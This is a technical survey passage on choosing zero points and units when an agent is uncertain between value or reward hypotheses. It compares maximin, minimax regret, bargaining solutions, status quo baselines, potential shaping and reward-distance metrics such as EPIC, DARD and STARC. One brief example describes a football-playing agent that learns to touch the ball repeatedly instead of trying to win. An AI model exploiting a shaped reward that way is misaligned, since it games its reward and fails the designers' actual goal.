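Worst-case rules ignore credences, so they don't satisfy this premise. On a narrow range scale, Up and Down tie in both menus under maximin and minimax regret. These rules therefore permit the bad plan but do not require it.

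On a narrow range scale, adding a third option can make maximin require a plan that has a lower expected value than another available plan under every hypothesis. Suppose a fair coin decides which menu the agent faces, and the coin has nothing to do with which hypothesis is right. After heads, Up scores 5 under u1 and 1 under u2, Down scores 4 and 4, and a third option scores 3 and −5. After tails, the scores under u1 and u2 are swapped. On a narrow range scale after heads, Up scores 1 and 0.67, while Down scores 0.5 and 1. Maximin therefore selects Up after heads, and likewise after tails. This plan has an expected value of 3 under each hypothesis, whereas always choosing Down would have yielded 4. The third option causes the loss by stretching the range of one hypothesis, even though it is worse than both other options under both hypotheses.

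This version also avoids two disputes about Gustafsson's case. One is whether the stakes could realistically depend on how the agent's moral credences change, which Gustafsson addresses with a more complex example. The other is whether to use probabilities conditional on each theory, as he does. The coin's chance of landing heads is one half whichever hypothesis is true.

According to Gustafsson, MEC never follows such a plan if the agent keeps the same exchange rate between theories throughout, even an arbitrary one. Maximin can follow one even when the scale is fixed and correct. Suppose the original scores in the six-option example are such a scale, and the agent sees a fair coin land before choosing from the six options. Maximin selects B whether the coin lands heads or tails, which gives 4 under each hypothesis. Choosing A after heads and C after tails has an expected value of 6 under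 u1 and 6.5 under u2. Minimax regret also selects B each time, so it does equally badly. Broad normalization therefore prevents losses caused by a shifting scale, but not losses caused by guarding against the worst case separately at each choice.

The agent could avoid both kinds of loss by choosing a whole plan before the coin lands and sticking to it, which is known as *resolute choice*. Gustafsson objects that a resolute agent ignores moral evidence that arrives after it has made its plan, and that nothing explains why the time of planning should have special authority later. The first objection has little force against maximin, which ignores changes in credence anyway unless the evidence rules a hypothesis out. The second still applies. After heads, the agent would choose A partly because C would have been available after tails, and Gustafsson finds it implausible that options the agent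 can no longer reach should matter.

A defender of maximin could instead accept the loss, arguing that once the coin has landed heads, choosing A yields only 3 if u2 is right, and that what would have happened after tails doesn't make up for this. But before the toss, this policy gives up an expected 2 under u1 and 2.5 under u2, so it is hard to call it safe by the standards of either hypothesis.

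### Weighing the possible options

A broad mean or variance requires a measure over options, which sets how much each one counts. *Statistical normalization methods* uses the agent's fundamental prior, the credences it had before any evidence. If the measure were instead the agent's current credences about which options it will face, the scale would change as the agent learned and acted. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on its past priors. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that nothing justifies the measure except that the theory needs it.

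The measure also keeps the variance from changing when the agent lists one option twice. Gustafsson points out that it doesn't prevent a change when the menu gains a separate option that is just as good as an existing one under every theory, because the new option has its own prior weight. Suppose the six-option menu gains such a counterpart to C, and all seven options have equal weight. A's lowest standard score falls from −0.16 to −0.38 and B's rises from −0.43 to −0.30, so maximin switches from A to B even though the agent has gained nothing of value.

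Total utilitarianism has no best possible option, because a world with more happiness is always possible, so its range over all possible options is infinite. The expected range across menus can still be finite. If half of the menus have a range of 1, a quarter have a range of 2, an eighth have a range of 3, and so on, the expected range is 2. If the ranges are instead 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each step adds 1/2 to the sum and the expected range is infinite. Whether normalizing by the expected range works therefore depends on how quickly the agent's prior probability of facing a decision falls as the stakes rise.

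An expected range sets only a unit. This is enough for MEC and minimax regret, but a maximin agent must also choose a broad zero, such as the expected lowest score. Calculating these expectations requires probabilities for menus, even if the agent adopted maximin because it had no idea what probabilities to assign to its hypotheses.

### When the feasible set changes

An agent whose abilities grow faces the same problem over time. Suppose an agent with equal credence in u1 and u2 uses MEC and measures both ranges over the six options. It accepts a change that adds 3 under u1 and subtracts 2 under u2. It then gains an ability that doubles the range of u1 from 10 to 20, which doubles the weight of u2 relative to u1. As a result, it accepts a second change that subtracts 3.5 under u1 and adds 1.8 under u2. Together, the two changes leave it worse off by 0.5 under u1 and 0.2 under u2. An agent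 that kept its original scale would have refused the second change.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) met a related difficulty in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, which studies how people weigh six goals of the US heart transplant system, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. The outcomes that allocation policies can achieve change with donor supply, the patient population and clinical practice, and a bound on regret for one feasible set does not generally hold for another. In the six-option example, A's largest regret is 1 if only A and B are available. It rises to 7 when C is added, although neither utility function has changed.

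Their solution is to ask people to compare hypothetical outcomes, which no current policy need be able to produce. Each outcome is a list of six non-negative scores, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. A person's utility function is a list of six weights scaled in the same way, and the utility of an outcome is the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights. Under the true weights u, the best hypothetical outcome has a utility of 1. If the agent chooses the outcome that is best under its estimate û, the regret is

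1 − û·u = ½‖û − u‖²,

where û·u is that weighted sum and ‖û − u‖ is the distance between the two lists of weights. A small regret over all the hypothetical outcomes therefore guarantees accurate weights, which remain useful when the feasible set changes. A small regret over the policies available today guarantees no such thing. In a study with 26 participants, the method needed about 40 comparisons per person.

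The hypothetical outcomes work as a broad reference set. Each person's best outcome has a utility of 1 regardless of which policies are feasible, so Zilberstein and colleagues can average people's weights without recalculating the scale when a new policy becomes possible. They still had to choose the set, and they first rescaled each goal to run from 0 to 1. Different end points for, say, life years would change the lengths of the weight vectors, and therefore how much each person's preferences count in the average.

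## Zero points set by a status quo or default

A single option is enough to fix a zero. If the agent scores the status quo, S, as 0 under every hypothesis, the zero doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. This is why maximin from the status quo selected C in the six-option example both with and without D and E. A *baseline* is an option, policy or outcome that serves as the zero in this way. The agent measures each option by its gain over the baseline d,

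(u_i(a) − u_i(d))/s_i,

and chooses the option whose lowest gain across the hypotheses is highest.

With S as the baseline and the range of 10 as the unit, A gains 1 under u1 and 0 under u2, B gains 0.4 and 0.1, and C gains 0.2 and 0.7. D and E are worse than S under u2, so their lowest gains are negative. Maximin selects C because its lowest gain, 0.2, is larger than that of any other option.

### What an available baseline guarantees

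If the agent can choose the baseline, its gain is 0 under every hypothesis. Maximin therefore selects an option whose lowest gain is at least 0, so that option is at least as good as the baseline under every hypothesis. This holds whatever the units, because dividing a gain by a positive number never turns it into a loss.

Other zeros don't give this protection. Suppose the menu contains only S, D and E. With the original numbers, maximin selects E, whose lowest score is 1, even though E is worse than S under u2. Minimax regret and range-normalized maximin also select E. An agent that measures gains from S stays at S and gives up a gain of 9 under u1 to avoid a loss of 2 under u2.

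The agent stays at the baseline whenever every alternative is worse than the baseline under at least one hypothesis. Adding hypotheses can only make this more common. If the hypotheses include both a utility function and its reverse, as in Turner's one-half theorem, no option has a minimum gain above 0, so the agent never has a reason to leave the baseline.

### Candidate baselines

The table shows what maximin selects for five baselines, with gains on the original scale. The agent again has to pick a single option.

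| Baseline | Its scores under u1 and u2 | Lowest gain of A | Lowest gain of B | Lowest gain of C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction (S) | 0, 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |
| Current policy, if it is B | 4, 4 | −1 | 0 | −2 | B |
| Random choice among the six | 5.67, 3.5 | −0.5 | −1.67 | −3.67 | A |
| Demonstrator who chooses E | 9, 1 | 1 | −5 | −7 | A |
| Worst score under each hypothesis | 0, 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | B |

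Setting the zero point at inaction favours options that improve on leaving things alone. The result of inaction can differ from the present state of affairs. If a patient is getting worse, no option keeps her as she is today, so the guarantee applies only to the policy of not treating her.

Using the current policy as the baseline entrenches it. An agent that already follows A, B or C keeps that policy, since none of the three is worse than another option under both hypotheses. The advantage is that nobody can lead such an agent through a series of switches to a worse version of the policy it started with. In the earlier example, an agent moved from B to C⁻ and then to B⁻, a slightly worse copy of B. An agent that measures gains relative to B refuses the first switch, because C⁻ is worse than B by 2.1 under u1.

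Using a random policy as the zero point favours options that do better than chance. The policy's score is the mean over the options, so it depends on which options are listed. The chosen option is also not guaranteed to do at least as well as the baseline, since this agent may not randomize. In the table, this zero point leads to choosing A, even though A is 0.5 below the baseline under u2.

Setting the zero point at a demonstrator's policy favours options that beat the demonstrator under every hypothesis. If the demonstrator is already very good, few options do, and the agent mostly copies it.

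Range normalization sets each value function's zero at its worst feasible score. These worst scores usually come from different options, so no single option would produce them all. A guarantee that every value function scores at least zero is then trivial, because every option meets it.

### The missing unit

A baseline fixes the zero point of each utility function but not its unit. With S as the baseline, maximin selects C if the unit of u1 is less than twice the unit of u2, and B if it is more. It never selects A, because A's gain under u2 is 0 in any unit.

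One possible unit is the largest gain over the baseline that any option offers under each hypothesis, which is 10 under u1 and 7 under u2. Each gain is then a fraction of the best available gain. Under u1 and u2 respectively, the fractions are 1 and 0 for A, 0.4 and 0.14 for B, and 0.2 and 1 for C, so maximin selects C. Bargaining theorists have studied this scale since the 1970s.

### Three ways to divide the gains

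In a bargaining problem, two or more people choose from a set of feasible agreements. The *disagreement point* lists the utility that each of them gets if they fail to agree, and the *ideal point* lists the highest utility that each could get from any agreement. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed drawing a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and choosing the furthest feasible point along it. Everyone then receives the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

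(u_1(a) − d_1)/(m_1 − d_1) = (u_2(a) − d_2)/(m_2 − d_2),

where d_i is person i's utility at the disagreement point and m_i is the utility at the ideal point.

Bargaining theory normally lets the parties randomize. If the agent in the example may also randomize, and S is the disagreement point, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is to choose A with probability 4/9 and C with probability 5/9. The expected gains are 5.56 under u1 and 3.89 under u2, each 5/9 of the maximum gain under that utility function. Doubling u2 doubles both its expected gain and its maximum gain, so the probabilities don't change.

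The egalitarian solution equalizes the gains themselves. It is maximin over gains with the units taken as given, so it needs a comparison of units. The older Nash solution (1950) maximizes the product of the gains. It doesn't need such a comparison, because multiplying one person's gains by a positive constant multiplies every product by that constant and doesn't change which option has the largest product.

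| Solution | Probability of A | Gain under u1 | Gain under u2 | Probability of A after doubling u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.44 | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.44 |
| Nash | 0.38 | 5 | 4.38 | 0.38 |
| Egalitarian | 0.33 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.55 |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions respond differently to options that are not chosen. Suppose the menu shrinks to S, C and a new option M, which has the same gains as the Nash solution in the table. The Nash solution is now M, so its gains are unchanged. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves towards C, with gains of 3.85 and 5.38, because the best available gain under u1 has fallen from 10 to 5.

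Kalai and Smorodinsky gave up this independence in return for *monotonicity*, which requires that the second person not end up worse off if, for every utility the first person might demand, the second could now get at least as much as before. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose disagreement gives both people 0, and they can mix agreements worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Both solutions select the last. If an agreement worth (1, 0.7) becomes available, the second person could get more than before at every positive utility the first might demand. The Nash solution selects the new agreement, which lowers the second person's utility to 0.7, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution raises it to 0.77.

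### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the moral theories in which an agent has some credence as the parties to a bargain. They use a version of the Nash solution in which credences are exponents. The agent maximizes

(u_1(a) − d_1)^p_1 × (u_2(a) − d_2)^p_2,

with a further factor for each further theory. Splitting a theory into two identical copies, and dividing its credence between them, doesn't change the product. They leave the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution aside.

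People who fail to agree end up somewhere, but theories don't literally bargain, so no fact settles what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several disagreement points:

- The worst score under each theory, taken either over all the options or only over the undominated ones.
- The *random dictator* point, which is the expected result of picking a theory with probability equal to its credence and following it.
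- Something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The choice makes a large difference in the six-option example, even with equal credences throughout.

| Disagreement point | Nash, one option only | Nash, probability of A if randomizing | Kalai-Smorodinsky, probability of A if randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of all options (0, 0) | A | 0.59 | 0.53 |
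| Worst of undominated options (2, 3) | B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Status quo (0, 3) | C | 0.38 | 0.44 |

An agent that can't randomize chooses a different option in each row. The random dictator point is an even chance of A or C. No other choice improves on it under both hypotheses, so an agent that starts from it and can randomize stays there.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a reason to leave dominated options out when computing the worst scores. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter or only humans do. Cash transfers score 10 if all creatures matter and 10 if only humans do, leaflets promoting veganism score 20 and 0, and eradicating a disease scores 15 and 9. A fourth proposal, to inject rats with random chemicals, scores −50 and 0. With equal credences and the disagreement point set at the worst scores among all the options, the Nash solution is to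 eradicate the disease without the rat proposal, but to fund cash transfers with it. Adding the rat proposal shouldn't change the choice, and it doesn't if the worst scores are taken only from undominated options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that an agent using MEC can restrict its range or variance in the same way, so this isn't an advantage of bargaining over MEC.

The disagreement point can even let a theory that the agent thinks almost certainly false determine the decision. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in a theory that scores two options 1 and 0, and 1% in a theory that scores them 0 and 1. If disagreement is worth 0 under both, the Nash solution chooses the first option with probability 0.99. But if disagreement is worth less than −99 under the first theory and still 0 under the second, the Nash solution chooses the second option for certain, because disagreement is so bad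 under the first theory that its bargaining position is very weak.

Another difficulty is that the result depends on whether the agent makes its decisions together or one at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

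| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats this as one decision, with the disagreement point at the worst of the undominated options, the Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories. If she treats it as two decisions, the solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected score of 0 under both. A maximin agent with a fixed baseline has a similar problem. If the default were to kill one and support homeless people, changing either choice alone would lower the score by 1 under one of the theories. An agent that considered the changes separately would therefore make neither, even though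 making both would gain 18 under each theory.

The Nash solution also favours compromise, because maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. It can recommend that a donor torn between poverty and animal welfare split the budget. However, it ranks a lottery that gives the whole budget to one cause equally with the split, provided the expected gains are the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the lottery. Maximin over expected gains also ranks the two options equally.

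Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of MEC. They think the best argument for bargaining is that it is somewhat less prone to fanaticism, but it isn't immune, and they aren't sure that fanaticism is always a mistake.

### Offsets in reward learning

Researchers who train agents from human behaviour faced the problem of setting a zero point in practice. They get their candidate reward functions from demonstrations or from a designer's rough specification, and neither kind of evidence determines the constant that can be added to all of a candidate's scores.

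In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, dealt with this by subtracting the expert's value inside the worst-case calculation. Each reward function is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and avoiding collisions, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The learner looks for the policy ψ that achieves

max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E],

where w is the list of weights, and μ(ψ) and μ_E are the expected discounted totals of the features under the policy and under the expert. The result is never negative, so the exact solution is at least as good as the expert under any permitted weights. If no expert is available, Syed and Schapire set the subtracted term to zero.

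They tried the method in a driving simulator, with these results:

| Baseline | Expert's speed | Expert's collisions per second | Learner's speed | Learner's collisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | Fast | 0.5 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | Medium | 0 |
| None | – | – | Medium | 0 |

The learner drove more dangerously after watching the fast expert than after watching one who tried to hit other cars, because the expert's score is subtracted from the learner's. The reward might depend only on speed, and then any policy slower than the fast expert would score below zero, so the learner has to match the expert's speed and accept some collisions.

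Syed and Schapire also show that the learner can do no more than mimic the expert when every feature appears alongside its negative, because no policy can then beat the expert under all the weights. They recommend including both forms of a feature when the designer doesn't know whether it is good or bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the inference step of inverse reward design ignores any constant added to the features in training, so they had to fix the constant separately for their worst-case planner. Suppose a robot must choose between two actions, and the designer encodes the features of the second as zeros. The second action then scores 0 under every candidate reward function, and the robot will choose it unless the first is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, since zeros in an encoding are usually arbitrary.

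They compared three ways to fix the constant:

- Giving the initial state a score of 0, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when the candidates disagree widely.
- Giving the average features from the training environment a score of 0, which makes it fall back on behaviour like that seen in training.
- Subtracting the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over all possible routes, which compares each route with the others available under the same candidate.

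The training average performed best, probably because the test maps were similar enough to the training maps that the robot could usually find a familiar kind of route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on the situation. The logarithm also removes shifts, but it doesn't double when the scores double, so it is not a valid zero for hypotheses whose units are arbitrary. In the six-option example it is 10.55 under u1 and 10.00 under u2, close to the best scores, and maximin selects B, as minimax regret does.

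Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, varied only the offset in their method. Their agent has a probability distribution over reward functions and can maximize its average result over the worst 5% of that distribution. They measured the result either as the policy's return or as its *baseline regret*, which they define as the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, so higher is better despite the name. In a small grid world, the agent saw one demonstration that kept to white cells and reached the exit, which left it uncertain how bad red cells were. The most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell when the result was return, but avoided red cells completely when it was baseline regret.

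The shortcut appears because some of the sampled reward functions penalize white cells too, and a shorter path reduces the total penalty. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels much of this penalty, since the demonstrator also crossed white cells, but leaves the risk of doing something the demonstrator didn't do.

A reward function can also contain an unintended baseline. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, extended the method to continuous control and tested it on a cart that moves along a track. The reward is b times the cart's position, with b uncertain and between −1 and 0.2. The cautious solution is to stay near the centre, which scores 0 for every b. If they had measured position from the left end instead, each candidate reward function would still have ranked the positions in the same order, but the cautious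 solution would have been to stay at the left end.

More recent work also uses baselines for other purposes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) chooses one reward function from the many that fit the demonstrations by maximizing the gap in return between the average demonstrator and a policy assumed to be much worse. A uniformly random policy can be used if there is no natural candidate for the worse one. Another approach removes the freedom that makes an offset necessary. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better worst-case returns when the adversary in max-min training can't make reward changes that leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

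### Is a baseline biased towards the status quo?

The obvious objection to a status quo baseline is that it favours whatever is already in place. It also gives less influence to hypotheses under which the status quo is bad. The worse the status quo is under a hypothesis, the larger every alternative's gain, and the less that hypothesis affects which alternative maximin selects. Suppose S scores −10 under u1 instead of 0, and the unit stays the same. The gains under u1 rise to 20 for A, 14 for B and 12 for C, so each of these options now has its lowest gain under u2. Maximin therefore selects C, the best option under u2, and u1 no longer affects the choice among the three.

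A defender can reply that every zero favours some option. In the example, a random baseline favours A, and a zero at the worst or the best score favours B. This shows that no zero is neutral, but some zeros may still be better than others, so the agent needs a reason for the one it uses.

The case for using the status quo as the zero point is strongest when the status quo is tolerable under every hypothesis and the list of hypotheses may be incomplete. For example, a robot that encounters lava for the first time has good reason to compare its options with familiar behaviour, which is less likely to be terrible in a way that none of its hypotheses captures.

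The case is much weaker when the hypotheses disagree about inaction itself. If the government considering a carbon tax took "no tax" as its baseline, the tax would be a loss under a hypothesis that counts only present people, and maximin would reject it however much future harm it prevented. If the tax were already in force and served as the baseline, maximin would keep it, because repeal would be a loss under a hypothesis that also counts future people. When two hypotheses rank two options in opposite ways, maximin selects whichever option is the baseline.

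## Canonical forms of reward functions

An agent that acts over many steps usually represents its value hypotheses as reward functions. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition, in which the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, discounted by γ per step. The policies are the agent's options, and a policy's value under hypothesis i is its score u_i.

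Designers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, and a careless addition changes what the agent learns to do. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a football-playing agent gets a reward for touching the ball, so it may learn to touch the ball again and again instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, avoid this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adding

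γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition. If states near the ball have a high potential, the agent gains by approaching the ball and pays the gain back when it moves away. Ng and colleagues prove that this change, called potential shaping, never alters which policies are optimal. Any other added reward may do so unless we know more about the environment.

### How shaping moves the zero

Along a path through the states s0, s1, …, sT, the added rewards come to

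[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + … = γ^T·Φ(sT) − Φ(s0).

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the term γ^T·Φ(sT) goes to zero on an infinite path. In tasks that end, the term is zero if every final state has zero potential, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) requires for shaping in finite episodes. Only −Φ(s0) remains, so shaping lowers the value of every policy from s0 by the same amount, Φ(s0).

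Shaping the reward function of one hypothesis moves its zero point, which matters to a maximin agent. Shaping u2 with Φ(s0) = −5 adds 5 to every score under u2, which is the same shift that made maximin select A instead of B. This shift doesn't change regret.

Small changes to the rewards can be enough. Adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, adding 0.05 to each reward under u2 raises every score by 5.

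If a maximin agent replans, the potentials of later states also affect its choice. Suppose the six options become available only after one step, in state s1, and someone shapes u2 with Φ(s0) = 0 and Φ(s1) = −5. Without discounting, u2 loses 5 on the first step and gains 5 on the second. At s0, the loss and gain cancel, and the agent plans to choose B. At s1, only the gain remains, so the agent chooses A. A minimax regret agent chooses B at both points.

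The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps improving the potential Φ throughout training. This doesn't change how an agent with a single reward function ranks policies. But a maximin agent compares returns across reward hypotheses, so each update to Φ(s0) would shift the zero point of the shaped hypothesis and could change which policy the agent chooses.

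Shaping rewards with a particular potential turns maximin into minimax regret. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), Ng and colleagues recommended Φ = V*, the highest value that any policy achieves from each state, because the optimal value after shaping is then zero. If we shape each hypothesis with its own V*, the value of every policy becomes the negative of its regret.

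### What the data leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function we can't detect even with unlimited data. Besides shaping and multiplication by a positive number, they describe what we can call redistribution, which moves reward between the states that an action may lead to while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, redistribution could replace rewards of 4 and 0 with 2 and 2. Redistribution also includes any change to the rewards for impossible transitions. Redistribution doesn't change the value of any policy.

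| Data | Changes the data can't detect | Zero | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact total reward of each complete episode | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start | Fixed | Fixed |
| Demonstrator whose mistakes follow a known formula | Shaping and redistribution | Open | Fixed |
| Choices between lotteries over episodes | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and positive scaling | Open | Open |
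| Optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Open | Open |

The demonstrator makes fewer mistakes when more reward is at stake, so the unit of reward can be inferred from how often mistakes occur, but only if the noise level in the formula is known. Preferences over lotteries determine an episode's total reward up to a positive affine transformation, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies. Noisy comparisons between pairs of episodes leave at least the zero point undetermined.

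The gap is wider when the agent learns in one environment and acts in another. Redistribution is harmless only while each action leads to the same states with the same probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if those probabilities change, data that would be the same with or without redistribution are consistent with any expected reward for the affected actions. If the change affects every action, the candidates include the reverse of every reward function, so by Turner's theorem the worst-case proportional regret is at least one half.

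Even in a fixed environment, a worst-case agent can't keep every reward function that fits the data. One shaped version of u2 lowers every policy's score by a million and another lowers it by a billion, so no policy has a lowest score and maximin can't rank them. Shaping doesn't change regret, but if the unit isn't fixed, rescaling the reward function can make any regret above zero arbitrarily large. No option in the six-option example has zero regret under both hypotheses, so minimax regret can't rank those options either.

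Maximin is also unsafe with a small sample of candidates. Suppose the agent's list contains u1, u2 and a copy of u2 shaped with Φ(s0) = 3. The copy represents the same preferences as u2, but the lowest scores are now 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so maximin selects C. An exact duplicate of u2 would have left the lowest scores unchanged.

### Three ways to cancel shaping

Canonical forms give each group of equivalent reward functions a single representative. Researchers developed them to measure how far a learned reward function is from the true one without training a policy on either. The method has three steps:

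1. Map each reward function to one representative of all those that differ from it only by shaping.
2. Divide the representative by a norm, which measures its overall size, so that multiplying all the rewards by a positive number makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its canonical form is

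C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is the average over a random action A and two independent random states, S and S′. Raising Φ(s) lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) equally, so their difference doesn't change. The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels Φ(s′) in the same way. The distance between two reward functions is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their canonical forms over a sample of transitions. It runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Applied directly to the scores of the six options, this formula puts u1 and u2 0.89 apart.

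Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts how well an agent performs after training on a learned reward. The agent had to steer around a wall to reach a goal, and the wall was in a different place in the test maze. The table shows distances from the true reward, measured on data from random actions, and the true return of the trained policies.

| Reward function | EPIC distance | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
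|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance predicts the return for every reward function except Mirage, which Gleave and colleagues designed to make the method fail. Mirage matches the true reward except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward than at the true goal. Random actions seldom reach the false goal. The distance rose to 0.40 when data from an expert was added to the data from random actions.

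EPIC uses no information about which transitions are possible. Gleave and colleagues count this as a strength, since transitions that are impossible in training may become possible later. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, see a weakness. A learned reward function has never met a home robot that teleports across a room, so the number it gives for this is arbitrary. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

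C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where a model of the environment supplies S′ as a successor of s and S″ as a successor of s′. DARD needs such a model, known or learned, and assumes that the environment won't change much. In a simulated robot-arm task, training on a reward learned from labels gave a return of 82.3, and training on one learned from preferences gave only 32.8. EPIC placed the reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ordered them correctly, at 0.064 against 0.050. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works poorly where all nearby transitions have almost the same reward.

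Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison metrics, whose canonical forms remove redistribution as well as shaping. Their simplest form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

where S′ follows the environment's own transition probabilities and V^π(s) is the value of a fixed reference policy π from state s. Samples from the environment are enough, so the method doesn't need a model, but someone has to estimate V^π.

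### From distance to regret

A distance is useful to a cautious agent if it limits how much the agent can lose by following the wrong reward function. Let J1 and J2 be the values of policies under R1 and R2, and suppose that R2 ranks policy π2 at least as high as π1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every STARC distance d, there is a constant U for the environment such that

J1(π1) − J1(π2) ≤ U·(max J1 − min J1)·d(R1, R2).

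The left side is the drop in return under R1 when the agent moves from π1 to π2. If π1 is the best policy under R1, dividing this drop by the range of J1 gives Turner's proportional regret. In the six-option example, u2 assigns A and S the same value, so an agent guided by u2 might switch from A to S and lose the whole range of u1.

A second theorem shows that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed positive multiple of the range times the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small, and the distance is zero exactly when both reward functions rank all policies the same way. An agent could merge hypotheses that nearly agree and lose at most U·d times the range.

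EPIC has a weaker guarantee. The regret from using R2's optimal policy is at most 16K·‖R1‖·d/(1 − γ), where ‖R1‖ is the size of R1 on transitions and K is large if the data poorly cover the transitions that the optimal policies use. Skalse and colleagues object that ‖R1‖ can be huge even when all policies have almost the same value, and prove that EPIC gives no bound relative to the range. They compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same kind of norm. Estimates were less accurate in a continuous task, where the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was estimated at 0.90 instead of 0. The other reward functions were still further away, in the expected order.

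### The zero that each form implies

A canonical form is itself a reward function, so an agent that plans with it also adopts the zero point it implies, even though canonical forms were not designed to compare how good an option is under different hypotheses.

The STARC form above is R shaped with Φ = V^π, apart from redistribution. It lowers every policy's value by the value of the reference policy, so the reference policy scores 0 and serves as a baseline. Skalse and colleagues used a uniformly random reference policy in their experiments, but their theorems hold for any reference policy. The maximin choice, however, depends on the baseline.

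EPIC implies a stranger zero. Write m(s) for the average reward E[R(s, A, S′)], and m̄ for the average of m over all states. The canonical form is then R shaped with Φ = m, minus the constant γm̄. It lowers every policy's value from s0 by

m(s0) + γm̄/(1 − γ),

which is the expected total reward of an agent that acts at random in an imaginary world where every action sends it to a random state. This zero depends on rewards for transitions that can't happen.

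Suppose the agent moves from s0 to one of six end states, one for each option, and stays there without further reward. Let γ be 0.9, let EPIC draw all seven states with equal probability, and let impossible moves earn 0. The zeros are then 11.10 for u1 and 6.86 for u2, and maximin selects A. If u1 instead gives −1 for every move from an end state to another state, all of which are impossible, its zero falls to 4.49 and maximin selects C.

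DARD doesn't imply a single zero. Its last term depends on both s and s′ in a way that shaping never does, and Skalse and colleagues point out that the transformed reward may not rank policies as the original does. In the example, suppose u1 also gives 10 for an impossible jump to A from any of the other five end states. DARD then lowers A's score by 7.5 relative to the other options, which puts A below B under u1. DARD may still be a good distance measure, but an agent shouldn't plan with its transformed rewards.

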